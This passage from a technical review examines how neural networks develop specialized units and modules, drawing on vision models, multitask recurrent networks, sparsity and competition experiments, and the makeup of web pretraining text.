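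The experiment separates the effect of labels from the effect of images better than comparing a face network with an object network can. However, similar activity patterns and shared features do not measure functional specialization. To learn how labels affect the division of units, researchers would need to repeat the ablations on all three networks that saw both kinds of image.

### Comparisons with visual brain areas

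Later work has weakened the argument that face-selective areas must result from training on faces alone. Prince and colleagues used the face units of their label-free network to predict activity in one part of the fusiform face area. Predicted and measured responses had an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.32 for a network trained only to identify faces. The label-free network was trained on far more varied images, which may explain its advantage.

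Janini and Cichy used a broader test, with 5,152 images in 40 conditions and brain scans of 32 people. They examined eight ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet without labels. In the final stage, 3.6 per cent of units had a stable preference for faces and 3.2 per cent for scenes. The face units' average responses to the 40 conditions correlated at 0.73 with those of the fusiform face area, and the scene units' responses correlated at 0.93 with those of the parahippocampal place area, a region that responds to scenes.

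The face units also resembled the brain area in preferring animals to inanimate objects and curved objects to angular ones. But unlike the brain area, they didn't reliably prefer cartoon faces or isolated eyes to objects. Janini and Cichy suggest that a better model might combine varied visual experience with training to distinguish faces, which fits the narrower effect of face identification that Gupta and Dobs found. They also distinguish between how a feature is learned and what it does, since general learning can produce features that later serve specialized functions.

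Khosla and Wehbe trained networks to predict brain activity instead of to perform a visual task. They used a separate network for each of four brain areas, and each network started with random weights and learned to predict its area's activity from the images people had seen. Units in the network for the fusiform face area came to respond to heads, and units in the network for an area associated with reading came to respond to signboards. These networks can't explain why the brain areas became selective, because the activity they learned to predict already contained the selectivity.

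Khosla and Wehbe also removed every image containing an area's preferred category from the training data, and the resulting networks mostly still preferred that category. A network could therefore learn to respond to faces from a face area's responses to other things. They conclude that the areas respond to general visual patterns that are especially common in their preferred categories. But the brain activity came from people who had seen faces all their lives, so the experiment doesn't show that a brain would develop a preference for faces without seeing any.

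## Recurrent networks trained on many cognitive tasks

The vision networks retain nothing from one image to the next. Many cognitive tasks have several stages: an animal sees a stimulus, remembers it after it disappears, and responds when a signal allows it to. Recurrent networks can perform such tasks because their activity persists over time. Different tasks often share stages, so researchers can use these networks to test whether units specialize in whole tasks or in operations used in several tasks.

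### Twenty tasks in one network

Guangyu Robert Yang, Xiao-Jing Wang and colleagues (2019) trained single recurrent networks on 20 tasks, most of them common in experiments on animals. The tasks belong to five families.

| Family | Tasks | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 3 | Respond in the direction of a stimulus |
| Anti | 3 | Respond in the opposite direction |
| Decision | 5 | Respond in the direction of the stronger of two stimuli |
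| Delayed decision | 5 | Do the same when a delay separates the two stimuli |
| Matching | 4 | Respond or hold still, depending on whether two stimuli match |

Stimuli could appear in either of two modalities, comparable to colour and motion. In some decision tasks, both modalities were present and the network had to ignore one.

The main networks had 256 recurrent units, whose activities $r$ changed according to

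$$\tau\frac{dr}{dt} = -r + f(W_{\text{rec}}\,r + W_{\text{in}}\,u + b + \text{noise}),$$

where $u$ is the input and $f$ is the softplus function, $\ln(1+e^x)$, a smooth version of the rectifier. The input contained the stimuli, a signal to wait or respond, and 20 rule units. One rule unit was active throughout each trial to indicate the task. All the tasks used the same stimulus inputs and the same outputs, and training interleaved them at random.

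To find out which tasks a unit took part in, Yang and colleagues measured how much its activity depended on the stimulus. Let $r_i(j,t)$ be the activity of unit $i$ at time $t$ under stimulus condition $j$. The unit's task variance for task $A$ is

$$TV_i(A) = \left\langle \left( r_i(j,t) - \langle r_i(j',t) \rangle_{j'} \right)^2 \right\rangle_{j,t}.$$

The inner average is the unit's mean activity over all stimulus conditions at that moment. If a unit's activity is 0 for half the stimuli and 2 for the other half, its task variance is 1. If its activity is 5 for every stimulus, its task variance is 0, as it is for any unit that only signals which task is under way. The measure also doesn't depend on how a unit codes the stimulus, so it can be used to compare very different tasks.

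The researchers divided each unit's task variances by that unit's largest and grouped units with similar profiles. This gave about 15 clusters in one network. They then ablated each cluster by removing its units' outgoing connections, and measured performance on all 20 tasks. One cluster was specialized for the Anti tasks, and two others were each specialized for decisions in one modality. Another was selective in both the immediate and the delayed decision tasks. Most clusters therefore seemed to serve a process that several tasks shared. Independently trained networks gave similar results.

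The two context-dependent decision tasks, which differ only in the modality that matters, show this division most clearly. Yang and colleagues compared each unit's involvement in two tasks with the ratio

$$FTV_i(A,B) = \frac{TV_i(A) - TV_i(B)}{TV_i(A) + TV_i(B)},$$

which is 1 for a unit involved only in $A$, $-1$ for one involved only in $B$, and 0 for one involved equally in both. For these two tasks, most units fell into three groups, near 1, $-1$ and 0. Removing either of the task-specific groups made the network fail at that group's task, while removing the shared group impaired all the tasks in the decision family.

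The rule unit for each context task had strong inhibitory connections to the group specific to the other task, much as context weights silenced units in the rich networks of Flesch and colleagues. The two task-specific groups also inhibited each other, and both excited the shared group. Each task-specific group thus selected the modality relevant to its task, and the shared group made the decision.

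### When the clusters line up with units

Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks to see which design choices affected clustering. The networks covered every combination of four activation functions, two architectures, two ways of setting the initial weights, four strengths of weight penalty and four strengths of activity penalty. The activation function mattered most to the number of clusters. More than 80 per cent of the networks with softplus or rectifier units had more than five clusters. About 80 per cent of those with tanh units, whose activity ranges from $-1$ to 1, or rectified tanh units, whose activity ranges from 0 to 1, had only two, the fewest the clustering method could return.

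Softplus and rectifier units have no upper limit on their activity, while both forms of tanh do. Yang and colleagues therefore associated clustering with activity that doesn't saturate, but left the reason open. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) proposed a different explanation based on non-negative activity, which the efficient-coding theory also assumes. They trained similar networks on 15 tasks and found that when activity could not be negative, each unit's variance was concentrated in fewer stages of the tasks, whether or not activity had an upper limit.

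Their argument is that computations which could interfere need orthogonal directions in activity space. For two activity patterns $x$ and $y$ with no negative entries,

$$x \cdot y = \sum_i x_iy_i = 0$$

only if no unit is active in both, because no term in the sum can be negative. Tanh units can have terms of either sign that cancel, so two orthogonal patterns can use all the same units. The argument is less strict for changes in activity, which can be negative even when activity is not. Two tasks can then have orthogonal coding directions over shared units, as in the earlier two-unit example. Driscoll and colleagues accordingly include the penalty on activity in their explanation.

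The tanh networks also had a modular organization. Driscoll and colleagues grouped task stages that had similar patterns of variance across units, and found similar groupings in tanh networks and in networks with non-negative units. In the tanh networks, however, these groupings did not correspond to separate sets of units, so an experimenter who ablates units one group at a time could miss them.

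The two studies disagree about rectified tanh, possibly because their methods differed. Yang and colleagues counted clusters, while Driscoll and colleagues measured the share of low variances, which can be high even if the units don't form many distinct groups. Also, in Yang and colleagues' study, networks with tanh or rectified tanh units learned all 20 tasks only if they had a gated architecture.

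In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the penalties on weights and activity had much less effect on the number of clusters, even though the range included no penalty. This is some evidence that specialization doesn't require an explicit resource constraint when tasks conflict. The result is consistent with the efficient-coding theorem, which doesn't cover interference between tasks. The number of clusters is also only weak evidence of how completely they are separated.

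### Reusable pieces of dynamics

Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points to explain what the clusters compute. A fixed point is a state in which a network's activity stays the same as long as its input does. A stable fixed point attracts nearby states, while an unstable one pushes them away in at least one direction. An unstable point can serve as a decision boundary because states on either side of it move towards different outcomes. A ring of fixed points can store an angle, such as the direction of a stimulus, because activity anywhere on the ring stays roughly where it is.

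Driscoll and colleagues call the dynamics around such a set of fixed points, when they carry out a particular computation, a dynamical motif. To test whether two tasks use the same motif, they gradually changed the input from that of one task to that of the other:

$$u_\alpha = (1-\alpha)u_A + \alpha u_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

They found the fixed points at each step of 0.05 and considered the motif shared if the relevant point moved smoothly and kept its stability. Two categorization tasks passed this test. Both used the same decision boundary and the same pair of stable points to remember the category. A task requiring an immediate response towards the stimulus and one requiring a delayed response away from it failed because the relevant fixed point jumped partway through. Failure is weaker evidence than success, since a different path between the two inputs might have connected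 the points.

A shortage of units did not seem to cause the sharing. Networks nearly ten times as large, with no noise in their inputs or units, still shared motifs. By contrast, Csordás and colleagues had found that networks that learned a series of digit tasks reused few weights until capacity ran out. One likely reason is that the cognitive tasks all share their inputs and outputs, so a network can reuse a computation without first learning to route information to it. The neural race described by Saxe and colleagues, which can favour shared parts, may also contribute.

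### Two tasks with a shared memory

Driscoll and colleagues trained one network on two tasks, MemoryPro and MemoryAnti. In both, a stimulus indicates a direction and then disappears. After a delay, the network must respond in the same direction for MemoryPro and in the opposite direction for MemoryAnti. The trained network separated the tasks while the stimulus was still present, then stored the direction of the coming response on a ring it used for both tasks. It could instead have stored the stimulus direction in both tasks and reversed it at the end for MemoryAnti.

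A simplified model makes the division of work explicit. For a stimulus at angle $\theta$, let the memory $m$ and the output $z$ be

$$m = s\,(\cos\theta, \sin\theta), \qquad z = g\,m,$$

where $s$ is 1 for MemoryPro and $-1$ for MemoryAnti, and $g$ is 0 during the delay and 1 during the response. If the stimulus is at 30 degrees, the memory holds 30 degrees in MemoryPro and 210 degrees in MemoryAnti. During the delay, a MemoryAnti trial with a stimulus at 210 degrees is in the same state as a MemoryPro trial with a stimulus at 30 degrees. The memory does not need to represent which task produced it. In the trained network, the change in $g$ corresponds to a rotation of the ring: during the delay the ring lies in directions that don't affect the output, and the signal to respond turns it towards directions that do.

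Suppose one group of units performs the reversal and another holds the memory. A third task, DelayAnti, requires a reversed response but leaves the stimulus visible, so it doesn't require the memory. Removing each group from this idealized network would have the following effects.

| Group removed | MemoryPro | MemoryAnti | DelayAnti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | spared | harmed | harmed |
| Memory | harmed | harmed | spared |

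Testing only MemoryPro and MemoryAnti would not reveal a double dissociation, because neither removal harms MemoryPro without also harming MemoryAnti. Testing MemoryPro and DelayAnti would reveal one. A damage matrix organized by whole tasks can therefore hide specialization when the tasks share operations, and adding a task that needs only some of those operations can expose it.

The ablations in the 15-task network agree with this picture. When Driscoll and colleagues removed a cluster associated with reversed responses, the dynamics changed markedly in MemoryAnti but hardly at all in MemoryPro. Removing a cluster associated with delayed responses left the stimulus stage of both tasks nearly intact, but the ring no longer rotated properly towards the output directions. The boundaries between clusters were partly arbitrary, and the researchers sometimes removed two neighbouring clusters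 together, so clusters match motifs only approximately.

Some computations did have dedicated units. The immediate Anti task and two tasks that required comparing exact directions each had a stage unlike any in the other tasks, and these stages did not group with others. Units can thus appear specialized for a whole task simply because no other task in the training mixture needs the same operation.

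Reuse also made new tasks easier to learn. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on DelayAnti and MemoryPro, which together contain the operations needed for MemoryAnti. They then taught the networks MemoryAnti by changing only the weights from its new rule input. The networks learned it about as quickly and as well as networks that had trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned to reverse a response learned MemoryAnti more slowly and less reliably.

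Yang and colleagues found that some tasks needed no further training. When they activated the rule inputs for Anti and delayed Go and set the input for Go to $-1$, the network performed delayed Anti well, even though this combination never occurred in training. A similar combination failed for a matching task, so the network had learned only some of the relationships between tasks.

### Spiking networks and economic choices

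The units in these networks have continuous activity, whereas most biological neurons communicate through brief spikes. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* (Pugavko, Maslennikov and Nekorkin, 2023) trained networks of spiking neurons on 12 similar tasks (six types, each in two modalities). It describes both specialized clusters and clusters with mixed selectivity that are responsible for different tasks. Specialization in recurrent networks therefore doesn't seem to require continuous activity, although the spiking networks also received an explicit input for each task.

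The 20 networks in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* were more realistic in other ways. Each neuron was either excitatory or inhibitory, and the networks learned by trial and error from rewards instead of from correct answers. They used nearly orthogonal directions for the sequential task, perhaps because it needed a memory stage that the other four didn't.

In these networks, different connections also handled different steps of making a choice. The input weights had learned to combine the quantity and probability of a reward into a value, and the recurrent connections compared the values. When the researchers removed all the recurrent connections, the networks could no longer choose, but their activity still contained information about the value of each option. All five tasks need both steps. This dissociation is weaker than a double dissociation, because after the removal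 value could survive only as information in the networks' activity, and the networks can't compare values without first computing them.

### Training tasks in sequence

Animals usually learn laboratory tasks one after another. A network trained this way tends to forget the earlier tasks, because training on a new task changes the weights that the old ones depended on. Yang and colleagues reduced forgetting by adding the penalty

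$$L_{\text{cont}} = c\sum_k \Omega_k(\theta_k - \tilde\theta_k)^2,$$

where $\tilde\theta_k$ is the value of weight $k$ at the end of the previous task and $\Omega_k$ measures how much that weight contributed to learning the earlier tasks. The penalty makes important weights expensive to change.

The protected networks specialized much less when they learned the two context-dependent decision tasks. Most units took part about equally in both, and the two task-specific groups nearly disappeared. The order of training alone can't explain this, because networks that learned the tasks in the same order without protection still developed the three groups. Yang and colleagues also found mostly shared units when they allowed only some of a network's connections to change. The mixing therefore seems to come from having too few weights that can change, which forces a network to reuse its existing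 units for new tasks. Training on all tasks together instead lets a network arrange its units to suit the whole set.

Recordings from the frontal cortex of monkeys trained on similar context-dependent tasks looked more like the protected networks. The neurons' preferences formed a broad distribution with one peak, without separate groups for the two tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that specialized circuits may develop for operations that are common throughout life, while adults learn new tasks by adapting neurons with mixed preferences. The resemblance supports this idea, but noise in the recordings could also make separate groups look like one.

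### Clustered or random neurons in the brain

Trained networks reuse computations across tasks, but *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* says it is unclear whether brains do the same. In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) tested for reuse within a single task. Mice heard two tones separated by a one-second delay. After another delay, they licked a spout if the tones matched and held still if they didn't. The mice had to remember the first tone during the first delay and their upcoming response during the second.

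The researchers recorded 515 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex and 241 in the posterior parietal cortex. In the prefrontal area, a classifier trained to decode the remembered tone from activity in the first delay could also decode the coming response in the second, and the reverse was also true. The experiment balanced the tone pairs, so the first tone alone did not determine the correct response. The result suggests that the same directions in activity space held two different kinds of memory, much as the ring in the trained networks held directions for two tasks. Mice whose prefrontal activity overlapped more between the two delays also performed better.

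A shared subspace could consist of randomly mixed neurons, so Osako and colleagues also examined the neurons individually. They described each neuron by its responses to the four tone pairs in each of four stages of the trial, 16 numbers in all. If the mixing were random, these profiles would point evenly in all directions, but in both areas they were significantly more concentrated. The best-fitting model had four clusters of neurons in the prefrontal area and three in the parietal area. One prefrontal cluster distinguished the tones while they were playing, and another carried information during both delays. Other clusters mixed sensory and response information, particularly in the parietal area.

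This is good evidence against completely random mixing, but profiles can be uneven without forming sharply separate groups. It also contrasts with *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, which found distinct categories of neurons only in primary sensory areas. Osako and colleagues inactivated whole brain areas in the mice, not individual clusters, so their causal evidence for the clusters comes from recurrent networks trained to reproduce the recorded activity. Silencing particular clusters in these networks disrupted particular computations.

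### What the rule cue supplies

In the multitask networks, the rule cue identifies the task before the stimulus arrives and usually stays on until the end of the trial, so the network never has to infer the task or hold it in memory. Ordinary data such as text may have no such label. The cue can also silence a whole group of units throughout a task, as it did in the context-dependent decision tasks. In the networks of Driscoll and colleagues, the cue moved activity to a suitable starting point before the stimulus appeared, and tasks with similar computations had nearby starting points. The cues were all equally different, so the networks must have learned these similarities from what the tasks required.

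A cue does not always lead a network to use the context. Without extra practice on the two context-dependent decision tasks, networks could learn to ignore the context and weigh both modalities equally, which is right about 75 per cent of the time. In both 15-task and 20-task training, the researchers therefore presented these two tasks five times as often as the others. Each training batch contained only one task, so each weight update was based on a single task.

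Other inputs can sometimes replace the cue. In the economic-choice networks, the cue was largely redundant after training except in the sequential task. The number of options and the way they appear can indicate what a network has to do. However, these networks received the cue during training, so the result shows only that trained networks can perform the tasks without it, not that they could learn them without it.

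## Experiments that limit connections, units and activity

A shortage of units or weights led to more sharing in several of the networks described so far, including those that Csordás and colleagues trained on a series of digit tasks. Béna and Goodman found that scarcity can also reduce sharing. They divided small networks into two modules in advance, then varied the size of the modules and the number of connections between them.

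### Two modules and two digits

Each module is a recurrent layer whose units all connect to one another. In the basic design, each module receives an image of a different handwritten digit. The network has to output one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. For example, if it must output the first digit when the parities match and the second when they differ, the answer for 4 and 7 is 7. The second module can recognize the 7 on its own, so the first module only has to send it the parity of the 4. This takes one bit, whereas identifying one of ten digits takes about 3.3. A network can therefore solve the task even if its modules exchange very little information.

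In the first version of this work, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) gave each module 100 units and allowed from one to all 10,000 possible connections in each direction. Training kept the number of connections fixed. Whenever a connection's strength fell to zero, the algorithm replaced it with another chosen at random. The version published in 2025 used modules of 25 units for the basic experiment, which was enough to solve the task with little capacity to spare.

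In the 2021 experiments, a probe on a module's full activity could identify the digits very well even when the module's recurrent weights were random and untrained, so it was of little use. Béna and Goodman therefore passed each module's output through a bottleneck of five units, which can carry the identity of a digit but little of the original image, and retrained only the weights after it. They also measured how strongly a module's activity patterns correlate when one digit is fixed and the other varies. If a module specializes in its own digit, its patterns stay similar when that digit is fixed.

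The third measure changed between versions. In 2021, the researchers used masks, as Csordás and colleagues had, to find the weights most useful for identifying a digit, and counted how many were in each module. In the published version, they used ablation instead: they trained a new readout to identify both digits from the activity of both modules, then switched one module off. This is a weaker test than removing units and measuring performance on the original task, because the network never depended on the new readout.

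### How modular the wiring has to be

As explained earlier, the modularity of the wiring is $Q = (1-p)/(2(1+p))$, where $p$ is the number of connections between the modules divided by the number possible. For $p = 0.11$, $Q = 0.89/2.22 \approx 0.40$, and for $p = 0.01$, $Q = 0.99/2.02 \approx 0.49$. The table also gives the approximate number of connections in each direction.

| $p$ | $Q$ | Connections, 25-unit modules | Connections, 100-unit modules |
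|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 625 | 10,000 |
| 0.18 | 0.35 | 112 | 1,800 |
| 0.11 | 0.40 | 69 | 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 6 | 100 |
| 0.0016 | 0.498 | 1 | 16 |

In the 2021 experiments, the probing and correlation scores began to rise only when $Q$ was above 0.49, near its maximum of 0.5. The mask score began to rise at lower values of $Q$, but not substantially until $Q$ was about 0.4. At a $Q$ of 0.35, when the wiring is already clearly modular, the modules could show little or no specialization. Scores for the 25-unit modules also rose sharply only near the maximum.

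Some of this sharpness comes from $Q$ itself. For small $p$, $Q$ is roughly $1/2 - p$, so reducing the connections between 100-unit modules from 100 to 1 removes 99 per cent of them but only raises $Q$ from 0.490 to 0.4999. Plotting specialization against the logarithm of $p$ makes the relationship clearer. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer specialized functions from a modular wiring diagram. Béna and Goodman suggest that the threshold may be so extreme because their task requires the modules to share only one bit, and a task that requires more communication might shift it.

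Another concern is that the most specialized networks performed poorly. Béna and Goodman report an accuracy of only about 60 per cent with 25-unit modules and the fewest connections. A network that recognized both digits perfectly but guessed which one to report would be right 55 per cent of the time, because two independent digits match a tenth of the time. These modules may have been separate largely because they failed to communicate. But this can't explain the whole effect, because the larger modules used in 2021 performed well at every level of connectivity.

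### Correlated digits and scarce units

In the published version, Béna and Goodman also varied how often the two digits were equal. When the digits were strongly correlated, the modules did not specialize, because recognizing one digit provided most of the information about the other.

Part of this effect could come from the measure. Suppose the digits are equal in 80 per cent of pairs and each module recognizes only its own digit. A probe tested on the same kind of pairs would still identify the other digit 80 per cent of the time. Rescaled so that chance is 0, that accuracy becomes 0.78, so two perfectly specialized modules would get a specialization score of only 0.22. But specialization is also less useful when one digit predicts the other. The efficient-coding theory would still favour separate units as long as every pair of digits occurs, but it applies to networks that are penalized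 for their activity, and these networks were not.

Specialization increased when letters replaced the digits and each module's letters came from a different set. Learning to recognize one set helps less with the other, and recognizing both takes more capacity.

The resource that mattered most depended on the inputs. When each module received only its own digit, specialization depended mainly on the number of connections between modules, because a module could get information about the other digit only through those connections. When both modules received both digits, specialization was weaker and depended mainly on module size. It appeared when the modules became so small that neither could recognize both digits by itself.

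This helps explain why scarcity had the opposite effect in other experiments. In the two-module networks, each module was too small to handle both digits, but the two together had enough units, so dividing the work let the network use all of them. When a whole network is short of weights, as in Csordás and colleagues' experiments, reusing weights is one of the few ways to fit in another task. Similarly, the units inside one of Béna and Goodman's specialized modules could be sharing all the work of recognizing its digit.

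### Outputs and time

The modules specialized more when they fed a common readout, and this did not require extreme resource scarcity. A five-unit bottleneck before the readout also increased specialization, possibly because it left more of the computation to the modules.

With separate readouts, the network's answer came from whichever module produced the largest output value. One module often produced most of the answers, especially when the modules had many connections between them. Training may have reinforced this, since the error signal reached the module with the smaller output only through those connections. A module that produces all the answers needs information about both digits, so it gets a low specialization score. Béna and Goodman point out that one module then produces the answer while the other supplies context, which is arguably also a division of labour, but their measures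 don't detect it.

Specialization could also change while a network processed a single pair of digits. In networks with separate inputs and a common readout, specialization fell as soon as well-connected modules exchanged information, then stayed level if the images did not change. If noise in the images varied from step to step, specialization kept falling because each step brought new information to exchange. When the two digits appeared at random times instead, a module whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialize in the other digit, then switched when its own appeared. A specialization score therefore depends on when it is measured, and a group of units can change function without any change in its weights.

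Béna and Goodman acknowledge that their networks are very small and that they designed the task to be divisible. They add that such a simple setup might prevent forms of specialization that larger networks would develop. Their measures compare only the two predefined modules, so they could miss specialized groups that span both modules or lie within one. Saha and colleagues show that measures of single units have a similar limitation. Because the researchers imposed the two modules, the experiments do not show whether scarcity would divide a network that starts out undivided.

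### Penalties on connections

Researchers can study an undivided network by penalizing its connections and letting training determine which ones remain. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 rectifier units to compute $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ from two seven-bit numbers. Each network gave all five answers at once, through separate outputs. The penalty was proportional to the absolute size of the weights, which tends to drive many of them to zero.

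The researchers estimated how much each weight affected each answer, then computed a score that rises as the influence of the important weights concentrates on fewer rules. At the end of training, the median score for the weights into the third hidden layer was 0.28 without a penalty, 0.48 with a weak penalty and 0.88 with a penalty five times as strong. Doubling the stronger penalty did not raise the score further. The weights into the first layer remained only weakly specialized.

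Having separate outputs for each rule may explain part of this pattern. If a unit in the last hidden layer keeps connections to only one rule's outputs, every weight into that unit affects only that rule. Units in the first layer, however, can affect all the outputs through the layers above.

Penalizing squared weights instead produced much less specialization. This is consistent with Whittington and colleagues' finding that networks mixed variables when they had a squared weight penalty but no activity penalty. Sparse connections thus seem to matter more than small weights.

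The specialized parts also worked when the researchers recombined them. To compute $a(a+b)$, they calculated the sum with a copy of the network that kept only the weights important for addition, then fed that sum and $a$ into a copy that kept only the weights important for multiplication. Under the two strongest penalties they tried, this combination did at least as well on that rule as the full network. But the researchers had defined the rules and given each its own outputs, and they note that it is unclear whether similar parts would emerge when tasks are implicit. Specialized weights are also weaker evidence than specialized units, for the reason given earlier.

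A penalty can make long connections more expensive than short ones, as in a brain. Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, placed the 400 units of a recurrent network on a square grid and trained it on the 20 cognitive tasks described earlier. For a weight $W_{ij}$ between units a distance $D_{ij}$ apart, the penalty was proportional to

$$|W_{ij}|\,(1 + A\,D_{ij}),$$

where $A$ sets the extra price of distance. The training method could also swap the positions of two units if this shortened the wiring.

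Only about 100 units remained important, and those with similar roles formed patches on the grid. When the penalty ignored distance, units with similar roles were no closer together than after a random shuffle. Swapping two units along with all their connections changes nothing in an ordinary network. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) explains that a penalty on wiring length removes this symmetry and encourages similar units to cluster. Recurrent networks had formed functional clusters on these tasks without such a penalty, so it probably explains where the clusters lie better than why they exist. *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* reports that recurrent networks became more modular when they learned several tasks than when they learned one.

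### Limits on activity

An activity penalty can encourage separate units, because a network with separate units can keep most of them silent on any one input. But in the comparison of 256 recurrent networks described earlier, activity penalties had much less effect on the number of clusters than the choice of activation function did.

Competition is a stricter limit because it allows only some groups of units to be active on each input. Training then mainly improves the groups that win. If one group initially responds slightly more strongly to dogs, it gets more training on dogs and becomes more likely to win on later dog inputs. A small initial difference can therefore grow into a division of labour. The same feedback can also make one group win on every input, leaving the other units unused.

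Some experiments avoid this problem by specifying part of the division in advance. In *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026), groups of spiking units learned to inhibit one another while training encouraged activity in the correct pathway for each input. This saved a great deal of energy, but inhibition never fully silenced the other pathways while the connections between them remained. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* describes a penalty on the information that two groups of units share. When a network had to produce the three variables of each of two chaotic systems, each group could become associated with one system. In some runs, though, the division between the groups did not match the division between the systems, so the penalty can force groups to differ without determining which job each one gets.

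Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, did not specify which inputs each group should handle. They trained a convolutional network to classify photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, and divided one of its fully connected layers, with 512 units, into four modules. Only the module with the strongest activity stayed on for each photograph. Let $q(x)$ be the probabilities of choosing each module for photograph $x$, computed from the strength of the modules' activity. Training minimized

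$$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\left[\langle H(q(x)) \rangle - H(\langle q(x) \rangle)\right],$$

where $H$ is entropy, which is 0 when one module is certain to win and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ when all four are equally likely.

The first entropy term favours a clear winner for each photograph, and the second favours equal use of the modules overall. If all four modules are equally likely for every photograph, both terms are 1.39 and the bracket is 0. If the same module always wins, both terms are 0, so the bracket is again 0. The bracket reaches its minimum of $-1.39$ when every photograph has a clear winner and each module wins a quarter of the time. Randomly assigning a quarter of the photographs to each module would also reach this minimum, so any meaningful division has to come from the classification task.

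The table compares this method with ordinary training and with a penalty that concentrates weights inside the modules. The last column gives the mutual information (at most 1.39) between a photograph's category and the winning module. CIFAR-100 is another collection of photographs, with 100 categories.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy (%) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | Ordinary | 58.8 | 0.04 |
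| ImageNet-100 | Weights concentrated in modules | 57.7 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet-100 | Competition | 57.8 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 47.8 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | Weights concentrated in modules | 49.0 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | Competition | 48.9 | 0.49 |

Competition made the modules much more selective with little or no loss of accuracy. Related categories, such as different kinds of dog, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. Concentrating the weights had almost no effect on selectivity, which agrees with Béna and Goodman's finding that modular wiring doesn't guarantee specialization.

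The limit on activity was not necessary for this selectivity. In a control experiment, Rossigneux and Haroun kept the entropy terms but left all the modules on during training, and the modules still became selective for particular categories. However, these modules depended on one another, and accuracy fell when only the winning module stayed on at test time. Limiting activity during training made each module able to work alone.

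Dividing the layer into more modules leaves a smaller share of it active, but this increased selectivity only when all modules had the same fixed width. In that version, the mutual information rose from 30 per cent of its maximum with 4 modules to 42 per cent with 16. In the main version of the method, where modules compete for a fixed total width, it was about 46 per cent with either number of modules.

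The modules appear less specialized when measured by ablation than by mutual information. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each category to the module that won most often for it, then removed one module at a time. The table lists the average loss of accuracy in percentage points for one network of each kind, with competition in both the second and third fully connected layers. For the ordinary network, the modules are arbitrary quarters of each layer.

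| Training | Layer | Module's own categories | Other categories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Competition | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

In the second layer, competition made the modules far more selective, but the gap between the harm that removing a module did to its own categories and the harm it did to the others stayed almost the same. The ratio rose somewhat, with about twice as much harm to the module's own categories as to the others, compared with 1.5 times in the ordinary network. The effect was clearer in the third layer, but removing a module there still lowered performance on the other categories by about 9 points, so the modules were only partly specialized.

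The method also produced selective modules in ResNet-18 and a small image transformer, with accuracy within a percentage point of ordinary training. But Rossigneux and Haroun limited activity in at most three layers, and usually in only one. All their networks learned from category labels, and they leave tests on language models to future work.

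## Is web text a mixture of separable tasks?

Most of the experiments described so far trained a network on a few tasks that researchers had designed to be separable. In pretraining, the only task is to predict the next token. Web text could still act as a mixture of tasks if it has the features that mattered in those experiments: distinct inputs, a cue that identifies the task, separate outputs, and variables that vary independently.

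### What pretraining text contains

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages. Developers filter it heavily, so the final mixture reflects their choices as well as the contents of the web. For example, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) built *Essential-Web v1.0*, an English dataset of 24 trillion tokens. They deleted duplicate pages, then applied a language filter that removed about half of the rest.

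One or two languages usually dominate even multilingual mixtures. *MrBERT* (2026) lists 6.11 trillion training tokens for a multilingual text encoder, of which 67 per cent are English, 9 per cent Spanish, 3 per cent German, 2.6 per cent code, 1.4 per cent mathematics and 0.01 per cent Irish. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model for which languages other than English and Chinese make up only 4 per cent of the corpus.

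In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted English web pages by topic and by format, with 24 categories of each. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and a much smaller classifier trained on those labels then labelled a corpus of 200 billion tokens. No topic dominates. The largest are entertainment (8.1 per cent) and politics (7.9 per cent). Formats are less evenly spread, with personal blogs making up 22.9 per cent, product pages 11.5 per cent and academic writing 2.7 per cent.

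Some subjects that matter a great deal for a model's abilities are rare in web text. Hojel and colleagues found that mathematics makes up less than 0.5 per cent of Common Crawl, while computer science and software account for about 7.5 per cent of a sample of 104 million pages.

### How topics and formats combine

Wettig and colleagues measured how much the topic $T$ of a page reveals about its format $F$ with the normalized mutual information,

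$$\mathrm{NMI}(T,F) = \frac{2\,I(T;F)}{H(T)+H(F)},$$

where $H$ is entropy and $I$ is the information the two labels share. It is 0 if topic and format are independent and 1 if each determines the other. The result was about 0.10, so knowing the topic removes roughly a tenth of the uncertainty about the format. Some pairs, such as software development and documentation, occur together much more often than chance would predict. Hojel and colleagues labelled pages in 12 ways, including subject, type of page and depth of reasoning, and found an average of 0.079 between different kinds of label.

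These values are low partly because both teams chose categories that would complement one another. The values show that nearly independent variables can describe web pages, but a network may learn to represent other variables.

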